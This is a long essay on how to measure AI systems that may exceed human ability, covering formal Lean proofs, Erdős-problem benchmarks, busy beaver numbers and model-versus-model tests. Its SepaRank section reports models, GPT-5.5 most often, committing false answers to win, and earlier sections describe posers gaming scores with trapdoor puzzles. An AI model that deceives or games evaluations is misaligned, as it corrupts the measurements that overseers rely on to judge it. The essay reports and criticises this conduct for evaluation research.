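Mathematicians usually accept a proof after experts have read it and found no mistake. A superhuman system's proofs may be too long or too strange for people to follow. If a proof is written formally in Lean, a fairly small program called the kernel can check that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, and nobody has to understand the idea behind the argument.

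Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls that writing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. AI systems have made it much quicker, but it is still a burden. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's famous claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The written proof took 18 pages. According to Epoch AI, a later formal version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep theorem that Lean's library did not contain. A test that accepts only formal proofs therefore measures the ability to formalize a proof as well as the ability to find one, so a system with the right idea can still score nothing.

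The kernel also doesn't check whether the statement means what people think it means. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and somebody who forgets this can turn a deep conjecture into a trivial one. Even a careful translator may have to choose between several readings. One Erdős problem mentions the "density" of a set of numbers without specifying which kind. An AI agent disproved the claim for one definition of density and proved it for another, and it remains open for a third. A person still has to read the statement, though this is far less work than reading the proof.

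### Two problems out of 68

Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, mostly about whole numbers, sets and networks. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website, where 652 were still open in August 2026. He picked 68 conjectures for Epoch AI's benchmark. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), each had to be important enough that a human's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

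A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture. The attempt ends after $300 of computation or 72 hours of working time, whichever comes first. The model works without human help or internet access, but has mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. To prevent cheating, the proof checker runs separately from the model. It compares the submitted statement with its own copy, rejects any proof that adds an axiom or leaves a step blank, and repeats the kernel's check from scratch.

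GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and changes to the harness. Astra solved five problems across all attempts. Together, the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
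|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch tried 56 of the other 63 conjectures between two and five times each. None of those 172 attempts succeeded.

A score of two against zero is weak evidence that Astra is better than, for example, Sol. Both models failed on 66 conjectures, which therefore give no information about their order. If the models were equally good, each of the other two conjectures would be as likely to favour Sol as Astra, and the chance that both favour Astra would be

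$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.25.$$

Statisticians call this a one-sided sign test. To bring the chance down to about 3%, Astra would have to solve five conjectures that Sol couldn't, with none going the other way. At Astra's rate of success, that would take about 170 conjectures.

The evidence looks stronger when all five models are considered together. If they were equally good, and each conjecture was solved by just one of them, Astra would have a 1/5 × 1/5, or 4%, chance of solving both. But this is evidence only that the five models aren't all equally good. The other four solved neither conjecture, so the test can't rank them against each other.

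Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time Epoch tested it on them, so its score is unlikely to be due to luck. It is less certain that Astra would still lead on 68 conjectures chosen by a different mathematician.

The result also depends on where Epoch set the limit. Astra's two successful attempts in the benchmark run cost $218 and $247, so with a limit of $200 it would presumably have tied with the others at zero. It also solved problem 1 in that run, but the attempt cost $405 and didn't count. (The attempts ran past $300 because Astra's prices weren't public yet and Epoch had used Sol's, which were about half as high.) With a limit of $450, the score would have been three.

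By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of these came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. OpenAI didn't work under Epoch's rules, so its proofs don't count as benchmark scores. The published solutions still complicate later comparisons because new models may learn them in training. Epoch's remedy is to remove such problems and compare all models on the rest. But the 17 include everything Astra has solved, so Astra's score on the remaining 51 is necessarily zero. A later model that solved one of those would appear to beat Astra even if it was no better.

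### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One of them concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is to determine whether a fluid that can't be compressed, and that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions, will always keep moving smoothly. A proof of any one of four statements in the official description would solve it. Under statements A and B, smooth motion lasts forever. Under C and D, which allow an outside force to push the fluid, it can break down.

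On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force. A vortex forms and becomes narrower and faster until, after a finite time, its speed is infinite while its energy remains finite. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version, and said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

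Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Human checking was slower, and the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said in September that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper (Science News, *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the one in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but the Lean check is not evidence that the paper's argument is correct.

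The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that, under the institute's rules, a solution must have been in print for at least two years and have won general acceptance before it can be considered for the prize. OpenAI's proof left open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed that it can, but they had not released a file of numerical data that others need to check a key step.

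It is hard to tell what the September result reveals about OpenAI's model, because nobody outside the company can separate the model's contribution from those of the harness, the enormous compute budget and the staff of mathematicians. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They finished 88 hours after OpenAI launched its first agents, and the work on this problem used some 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI's researchers put the cost of running the agents at millions of dollars. The researchers also steered the search. They told some groups to look for a proof of smoothness and others for a breakdown, moved agents over from other problems after a success on a related set of equations, and passed the most useful ideas from one group to another.

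OpenAI had started after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. Even an unconfirmed rumour that a problem is within reach helps a developer decide where to use its computation. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), worries that if a rumour is enough to set off a huge AI effort, mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas. That would also make it harder to find open problems for a public test.

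### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, about 9% of the attempts produced results that OpenAI considered worth publishing. OpenAI says most results followed a single procedure and used, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

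International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of fast algorithms, and a claimed answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras. Another manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

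Many, but not all, of the results have Lean proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that OpenAI had published about half of them without full verification. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the first withdrawals came within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* notes that OpenAI also revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements and citations. Lean would catch a sign error, so the formally proved results deserve much more trust than the others.

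OpenAI says nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent, but it has released neither the model nor the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can replicate them. A Lean proof can show that a theorem is true, but not how many attempts the model made or who helped.

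Outsiders have since accepted two other major results. On 26 October, OpenAI said a model had proved the first half of another Millennium problem, which concerns whether Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Five external physicists checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They added that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

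On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, and released 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), James Maynard of the University of Oxford puts his confidence in the proof at 98 or 99%. If the proof is right, the weaker claim in OpenAI's manuscript is also true, even if the manuscript's own argument fails.

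Nobody has read the whole Riemann proof, and Alpöge says he doesn't yet fully understand the parts Claude worked out. Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University trusts the computer because it is "way pickier than I am". Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in Lean, complains that AI companies are doing only one part of the job. The Association for Human Mathematics has asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

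To rank systems by the theorems they prove, somebody has to judge how hard each theorem was to prove, and this usually requires understanding the proof. So whether people understand a system's proofs can matter even when the only goal is to measure what the system can do.

### Hard problems and neglected ones

Nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it. Problem 1 on Bloom's list is to find how small the largest member of a set of whole numbers can be if every selection from the set has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 works, but so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The problem stayed open for 95 years until Astra disproved the conjecture for $405. We can't tell from the price whether the problem was always easier than it looked or Astra is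 extraordinarily good.

Mathematicians had sometimes guessed the wrong answer. In Problem 74, the points of a network are coloured so that linked points always differ. The question is whether every finite part of a network can come extremely close to needing only two colours while the whole network needs infinitely many. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that this was possible. Astra proved that if the finite parts come close enough, three colours are always enough for the whole network. Adamczewski and Bloom call the argument elementary, and Astra found three distinct versions of it in six attempts. A mathematician who had started from the opposite guess might have found it decades ago.

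Other problems had remained unsolved for lack of labour. The Yang–Mills proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's approach, only great complexity, and believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. Ten thousand agents are a good substitute for those ten mathematicians. Perseverance on that scale is an advantage over humans, but it is different from having an idea that nobody else could have had.

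Tao keeps a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. He warns there that the problems range from a core of extremely hard ones to many that few people have worked on, a lot of which are easy for current AI tools. Bloom likewise says that many of the problems AI solved were obscure until his website made them popular, and that they were solved with small changes to well-known techniques. However, he regards a few of the solutions, including the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, as a watershed for AI in mathematics, because those problems were famous and had been the subject of many papers. Before the benchmark, he estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems as significant as the 68.

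A success rate means little unless we know how hard the problems are. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, which they had not selected for interest, and it resolved nine (2.5%). Astra's success rate was almost the same, 2.9%, on Bloom's much harder list.

One way to know the difficulty in advance is to use problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. A project called First Proof does this, and in its second round at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. But thirty referees had to mark the 39 solutions by hand. And like the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, these can't be harder than their authors could solve.

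Importance is even less objective than difficulty. Epoch AI sorts the problems in another of its benchmarks into tiers of significance, which *About FrontierMath* (2026) acknowledges are based on mathematicians' opinions. Bloom, who helped to choose those problems, expects every mathematician to find some of them pointless. His own selection of 68 Erdős problems leans towards his favourite topics, and seven of them are about Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. He says a single new idea about these sets might solve all seven, though this would surprise him. A system that happened to have this idea would score 10%, the same as a system that had seven unrelated ideas of equal depth and solved one problem with each.

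Proving theorems is also only part of what mathematicians do. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Daniel Litt, who finds discovering the statements he needs much harder than proving them. When a test supplies the conjecture, someone has already discovered the statement to prove.

Tao said in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that most of the evidence had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help. It can also be unclear how much of a solution already existed in the literature. Epoch's benchmark addresses most of these complaints, but its fixed budget of $300 may rule out the achievements that people most want to compare, such as the Navier–Stokes run, which cost thousands of times more.

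Even with full disclosure, it is hard to rank two systems that solve different problems. OpenAI's model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Claude, working with Alpöge, produced the Riemann proof, but these results don't show which system is the better mathematician. Chess engines can play another match from the same position, but the companies can't simply swap problems, because each solution is now public and could help the other system.

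### Does mathematics have a top?

The busy beaver numbers are perhaps the clearest example of a scale in mathematics that has no end.

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It moves along an endless tape one cell at a time, reading and writing 0s and 1s according to a table of rules. The table has a pair of rules for each of the machine's states, so the number of states measures the size of the program. Some machines halt and others run forever. The *n*th busy beaver number, BB(*n*), is the largest number of steps that any *n*-state machine starting on a blank tape takes before halting. Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver numbers in 1962.

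The first four busy beaver numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but they couldn't rule out a longer run by one of the about 17 trillion other five-state machines. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed the proof that every other five-state machine either halts no later or never halts. Its members wrote the proof in Coq, a language similar to Lean, so that a computer could check it.

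The sixth number, BB(6), is vastly larger. A tower of powers (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) with 65,536 twos has a value far too large to write out. By 2025, members of the collaboration had shown that BB(6) is larger than a second tower, in which the number of twos is that value.

Nobody had found its exact value by then, and one obstacle was a machine called Antihydra. In effect, it starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5, rounding down. It halts if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so the machine almost certainly runs forever. But when the collaboration found it in 2024, no known method could prove this, and the problem resembles others that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades.

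No program can compute all the busy beaver numbers, because such a program could also solve the halting problem. To find out whether a machine with *n* states ever halts, it would compute BB(*n*) and run the machine for that many steps. If the machine hadn't halted by then, it never would. No program can decide this for every machine, so the general problem is undecidable. That does not make any particular number unknowable. BB(5) has been determined, although it belongs to the same undecidable problem as BB(6).

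A stronger result is that a program that never gives a wrong busy beaver number can give only finitely many correct ones. The numbers keep growing, so each correct value is also an upper limit for all the earlier ones. If the program could give infinitely many values, it would have an upper limit for every *n*, which is enough to solve the halting problem. Any AI system that runs on a computer and makes no mistakes therefore has a highest busy beaver number it can give, and a better system could in principle go further.

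The answers become hard to check before the scale ends. In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described a Turing machine with 7,910 states that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and halts only if it finds one. Others have since reduced it to fewer than 750 states. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never halts, but the axioms can't prove this, because Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. The axioms therefore can't determine the busy beaver number BB(750) either. A system could offer a proof based on stronger axioms, but people would have to decide whether to believe those axioms, which a proof checker can't verify.

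The same difficulty could affect ordinary open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom mention that a conjecture in their benchmark might be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms. A system that failed on such a conjecture would score zero, the same as one that failed on a merely difficult problem.

The large gaps between busy beaver numbers are a more immediate problem for ranking systems. Mathematicians proved the third value in 1965, the fourth in 1983 and the fifth in 2024. Any language model can now recite the first five values, so the first new point on the scale is BB(6). Finding it may require solving problems like Antihydra, and a system could be far better than every human mathematician without finding it. Two systems that both fail would get the same score, however much they differ in ability.

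Testers could add smaller steps by counting how many of the unresolved six-state machines a system can settle, or by scoring it on the longest-running machine it can prove halts. A formal proof could confirm either result, and nobody would need to know the answer in advance. But the steps would still be very uneven, because a single new technique may settle thousands of similar machines at once and the rest may all be out of reach. Bloom's list has the same weakness on a smaller scale. In Epoch's tests, Astra solved two of the 68 problems on every attempt and never solved 63 others, which leaves only three that could reveal a small improvement.

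## Tests written by machines

Bloom had to choose his 68 conjectures without knowing which ones AI systems could solve, and most turned out to be useless for comparing the systems. The systems may be better at finding problems of the right difficulty. If they set problems for one another, the problems can get harder as the systems improve, as opponents do in chess. A computer can still check the answers, as it does in mathematics.

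Mathematicians once competed in this way. In 1535, Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to a contest. Each deposited thirty problems with a notary, and whoever solved more of the other's within fifty days would win. Fior knew a secret method for one type of cubic equation, and all his problems depended on it. Tartaglia worked out the method for himself and solved all thirty, while Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

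### Duels between models

In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 19 models each wrote 30 problems and attempted the other models' problems. A program compared each solver's answer with that of the model that wrote the problem. If any solver's answer differed, another model, GPT-5.4, read the problem and the proposed solutions. It discarded the problem if there was no single right answer, and otherwise chose which answer to count as correct. It discarded 11 of the 570 problems.

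The solvers' ratings come from the Elo formula, with each problem treated as a rated opponent. A model's rating as an author is the average difficulty of its problems, and its overall rating is the average of its solver and author ratings. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems and came first overall, with 1919 points to GPT-5.4's 1870. GPT-5.4 would have come first if solving had counted for more than about 74% of the overall rating instead of half.

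Thirty-nine percent of the problems were answered correctly by every solver, so they are almost useless for telling which solver is better. But the problems became harder as stronger models joined. Of the problems written by the two newest models, 27.6% were too hard for at least one of the three best older solvers, compared with 8% of the problems written by other models.

GPT-5.4 was both a contestant and the judge. When Xu and colleagues repeated the judging of 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two judges agreed 97.5% of the time on whether to keep a problem. They chose different answers to only two problems, and each was wrong once. This is reassuring for now, but if a much better model were the only one to solve a problem, a weaker judge might mark its answer wrong, as Manheim's grandmasters would with a superhuman chess move.

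*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) uses no judge, because each puzzle is a short Python program that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one that accepts any number between 10¹⁸ and 10⁶⁰ that is both a perfect square and a sum of the form 1 + 2 + 3 + … + n. The number 36 has both properties but is too small. GPT-5.4 found an answer.

The poser, the model that sets the puzzle, must also supply an answer. If the program rejects that answer, the opponent gets a point. If the program accepts the poser's answer but rejects the opponent's, the poser gets a point. If both answers work, neither model scores. Eighteen models played 918 duels of 14 rounds each, which cost about $2,350 in total, and Henniger and Poesia fitted Elo ratings to the results. GPT-5.4 came first with 1746, ahead of the newer GPT-5.5 with 1445 and Opus 4.8 with 1337.

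The top two models solved 98.9% and 97.6% of the valid puzzles they received, so solving hardly separates them any more. Posing still separates them, as GPT-5.4 won 60.4% of its rounds as poser and GPT-5.5 won 38.2%.

### Private information and trapdoors

A poser can stump its opponent without being more intelligent, most simply by asking about private information, as in "What number am I thinking of?" A checking program doesn't prevent this, because it need not contain the number itself. The poser can put the number through a hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled string that is practically impossible to reverse. The program then contains only that string, and anyone can check a guess by hashing it and comparing the results.

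This is a trapdoor problem, one that is easy for whoever built it and extremely hard for everyone else. Factoring the product of two large primes is another example. One of GPT-5.4's puzzles amounted to factoring a large number with the divisor 2¹²⁷ − 1, and Grok 4.20 failed to solve it. An ingenious solver might have thought of trying 2¹²⁷ − 1 because it is a famous prime. If the number had been the product of two sufficiently long random primes, the solver would have had no such candidate to try.

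A weak model can set trapdoor problems that a much stronger one can't solve. If every model did this in every round, all duels would end in a draw, regardless of the models' abilities. The best puzzle-setters in The Token Games already tend toward such problems. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's puzzles involve hashing, and about half of GPT-5.5's involve cryptography.

One remedy is to make the poser solve its own problem again without its notes. Henniger and Poesia ran this check after the duels, though it didn't affect the ratings. GPT-5.4 solved only 82.8% of its own valid puzzles. It couldn't solve 99 of the 431 puzzles with which it had beaten an opponent. Without those 99, its win rate as poser would have fallen from 60% to 46%, still higher than any other model's.

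The remedy is imperfect because a fresh copy of the poser can have an advantage over other solvers. Language models asked for a random number tend to repeat certain choices, so a copy might guess the number the original chose when no other model could.

### SepaRank

Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose a different remedy, SepaRank, in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*. A model that poses a question earns points only if some of the other models answer it correctly and others don't, so it gains nothing from a question that everyone fails.

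Each round has four steps:

1. The poser writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer, which the solvers can't see.
2. Each solver in a panel states the probability that the committed answer is yes.
3. The poser receives a reward for how far apart these probabilities are.
4. Each solver receives a penalty for how far its own probability was from the committed answer.

With $m$ solvers, the poser's reward is four times the variance of their probabilities, according to the newsletter article *measuring intelligence beyond human*:

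$$P = \frac{4}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(p_i - \bar{p})^2$$

Here $p_i$ is solver $i$'s probability and $\bar{p}$ is the panel's average. The factor of four makes the highest possible reward 1, which occurs when half the panel gives a probability of 0 and the other half gives 1. A solver's penalty is its Brier score, $(p_i - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the committed answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A solver that always gives 50% gets a penalty of 0.25.

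One question from the trial asked whether Windsor in Canada is farther south than Detroit. (It is.) Suppose five solvers give these probabilities:

| Solver | Probability of yes | Penalty if the poser committed to yes | Penalty if it committed to no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

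The average probability is 0.6. The squared differences from it are 0.09, 0.09, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.112, so the poser's reward is four times that, or 0.448.

If the poser asks instead whether the number it is thinking of is odd, every sensible solver answers 50%, the variance is zero and the poser earns nothing. The same happens when a trapdoor problem is turned into a yes-or-no question. In the trial, one question asked whether the 1,000th decimal digit of π is odd, and a small model that couldn't work out the digit rightly answered 50%. This protection depends on solvers answering 50% when they can't work out the answer. GPT-4o mini was on the wrong side of 50% in 40% of its answers, often confidently, and its average penalty of 0.388 was worse than it would have got by always answering 50%. Panels that include such models can disagree even about a question that nobody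 can answer.

A poser can also magnify small differences by combining many questions into one. Suppose one solver is 99% sure of each of twenty facts and another is 95% sure. If they treat the facts as independent, their probabilities that all twenty are true are 82% and 36%. In a panel of these two, the reward rises from 0.0016 for a single fact to about 0.21. Han and colleagues' forum post *how to measure intelligence beyond human scale* suggests that this may be a legitimate way to make a question harder. Combining questions would help to separate very strong systems, much as a long resource contest magnifies a small advantage.

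### Eleven models and a lot of lying

The trial used 11 models from five companies. In ten games of 20 rounds, each question was a Python program, and solvers had to predict whether it would return 0 or 1. Another ten games used questions in ordinary English. In each round, every model posed one question to a panel of five others. Every five rounds, the method adjusted the panels to include stronger models more often, so that posers would gain less from merely separating weak models from strong ones.

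In each round, a model's score is the average of its results as poser and solver, each measured in standard deviations from the average of all the models. In the program games, GPT-5.5 came first with a total of +12.9, about 0.65 standard deviations above average per round. GPT-5.4 followed with +9.7 and Qwen 3.7-Max with +3.3, while GPT-4o mini came last with −6.9. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 also led the games in English, but the difference between them was too small to distinguish from chance.

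SepaRank scores correlated at 0.94 with the models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks, which is impressive for a test with no human-written questions or human judges. But the models ranged from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, and a high correlation over such a wide range of ability doesn't show that the method ranks the strongest models correctly.

To save money, the researchers also ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting, or with reasoning switched off. Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did very badly, but they improved in a later run that let them reason first. The published order may partly reflect which models perform best with little or no reasoning, and few people would use them that way for difficult work.

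The more serious problem is lying. In the program games, 13% of the committed answers were the opposite of what the program returned. Questions with false commitments earned their posers 2.4 times the reward of questions with true ones. GPT-5.5, the winner, had the highest share of false commitments, at 41%, and it sometimes reused the same kind of program with a true answer one time and a false one the next.

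The formulas make lying cheap. The committed answer doesn't appear in the poser's reward, so the poser in the Windsor example gets 0.448 whether it commits to yes or no. But if it commits to no, the three solvers who know their geography get the largest penalties, and they are also its competitors. Once models have seen some lies in the record of earlier rounds, a trivial question can divide the panel, because some solvers answer truthfully and others expect a trick. One model asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to no. (The factor of 2.4 may exaggerate the benefit of lying, since the model that lied most was also very good at writing questions.)

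Claude Opus 4.8 did the reverse. Its commitments were honest 97.5% of the time, and 92% of its programs contained comments, many of which explained what the code did. It had the third-best average penalty as a solver, but its helpful programs rarely separated the solvers on the panel, and it finished fifth. As in Vending-Bench, the score reflects willingness to deceive as well as ability. Testers could remove most of the benefit of deception by running the programs and scoring solvers against the real output, but they would again need a judge for questions with no checkable answer, which SepaRank was meant to make usable.

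Some questions divided the panel without testing knowledge. One was "Is your player name one of the following five names", which solvers who took it literally answered differently because their names differed. GPT-5.5 noticed that the poser of such a question had always committed to the answer that was true for itself, and used this to predict the commitment. This takes skill, but the skill is closer to reading an opponent at poker than to solving a problem. Models also copied questions that had worked. According to *measuring intelligence beyond human*, duplicates in the English games rose from 3% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five.

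### An exam that humans can't pass

*Measuring ASI*, a blog essay from February 2026, proposes that an AI system should prove its superiority by setting an exam for people. Human experts must be unable to answer the questions, even with search engines and other AI models. The system must have the answer key, and the answers must be easy to understand and verify once revealed. The essay calls any system that can do this "obviously an ASI".

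The essay's own trial immediately produced a test that relied on private information. Gemini 3.1 Pro's test was to reproduce a specific 20-word sentence from the first letter of each word, the sentence's total Scrabble value, and the sum of the numeric codes that computers use for its characters. Many other sentences would presumably fit these clues. The answer key was also wrong, because the codes in the printed sentence add up to 14,016, not 14,048. Gemini had used the code for a lowercase m instead of the capital M at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 listed ten words that supposedly followed a hidden rule, but the rule it gave failed on the first word.

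The essay's fourth condition, added in response to puzzles of this kind, is that the system must be able to solve its own exam without the key. This rules out most trapdoors. A reader suggested factoring a 2,048-bit number of the kind used in encryption. If an outsider chose the number and kept the factors secret, a correct answer would be remarkable, though it might come from a new kind of computer rather than a more intelligent system.

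Showing that humans can't answer a question is also hard. Somebody has to try, and a week of failure doesn't show that a larger group would fail in a year. The essay acknowledges that human examinees make the test slow and that people vary much more than copies of a model do.

The conditions may also be too weak. Erdős's Problem 74, which GPT-6 Astra solved on every attempt, would have nearly met all four as an exam question, although Astra didn't invent it. Yet few people would call Astra superintelligent because of one theorem about colouring networks. An exam on many subjects would be better evidence, but outside mathematics and computing, few answers are both unknown to experts and easy to check. Such an exam would also give only a pass or a fail, so it couldn't rank two systems that both pass.

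### SuperARC and compression

A simple computer program can also write the test, if there is a formula for how hard each question is. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) bases difficulty on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. A string such as 010101010101 is simple because a short program can print it at any length. For a string of coin tosses, there is usually no program much shorter than the string itself. The paper describes its test as related to Chollet's ARC puzzles, but without hand-picked problems.

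To estimate a string's complexity, the researchers run an enormous number of tiny programs and record the output. A string counts as simple if many of the programs print it. For longer strings, the researchers combine the estimates for short pieces.

In one task, models that specialise in sequences had to predict the last digit of a string of 0s and 1s. Some strings followed a hidden rule, and on those the best model, Lag-Llama, was right about 70% of the time. Two others barely reached 50%, the rate expected from random guessing. Other tasks asked language models to write several different formulas or programs that generate a sequence.

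The main score comes from a task with 100 short binary strings, for which a model must find a formula that reproduces each one. The researchers sort correct answers into real formulas, lists of the positions where a 1 occurs, and plain copies of the string. The score is

$$\varphi = \delta_1\rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100},$$

where $\rho_1$, $\rho_2$ and $\rho_3$ are the shares of answers of each type, in that order, and each $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 for how well those answers compress the strings.

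| System | Real formulas | Position lists | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own method | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| o1-preview | 0% | 29% | 0% | 71% | 0.012 |
| Gemini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |

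GPT-4.5 got every string right but scored 0.042 because it only listed positions. Claude 3.5 scored almost as much because it produced six real formulas, even though it got four-fifths of the strings wrong. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the table is weak evidence about current systems.

The top method's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the same method estimates complexity for the scoring. The low scores are also open to doubt. Fewer than one string in 500 has a description at least 10 bits shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs. Copying is therefore close to the best possible answer for a typical random string, yet the formula gives it a hundredth of the credit.

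A broader objection is that compressing short sequences is a narrow skill. Like Stockfish, the method with the perfect score can't write a letter or plan a journey. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't capture every aspect of human cognition, but argue that abstraction and prediction are central to intelligence. They may be right, but 100 binary strings are a very small sample of the things there are to predict. The language models did much better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers. The researchers attribute this to memory and prefer to test only binary strings, which makes the test even narrower.

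Compression can also be a broader test. Any system that predicts text can compress it, since a word it gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store and a word it gave 1/1,024 takes ten. A tester could use new articles, recordings and scientific measurements, which together require knowledge of many subjects to predict. The tester can easily check the result by unpacking the file and comparing it with the original, and doesn't need to know the best possible score in advance. However, much of the data may be noise that no system could predict. If noise takes up 99% of the compressed file, a system that halves the rest makes the file only 0.5% smaller.

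## Whether the measures rank systems alike

GPT-5.4 won The Token Games, about 300 Elo points ahead of GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 finished ahead of GPT-5.4 in SepaRank's program games. Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. Each model set 714 puzzles in The Token Games, so their win rates as posers (60.4% and 38.2%) have standard errors of only about two percentage points, and the gap in SepaRank was also larger than the noise. The order may have changed because SepaRank ran the models with little or no reasoning, or because the two contests reward different things.

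If games, resource contests and mathematics all measured one quantity, they would rank the same systems in the same order, apart from noise. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about a similar claim for people.

### The general factor

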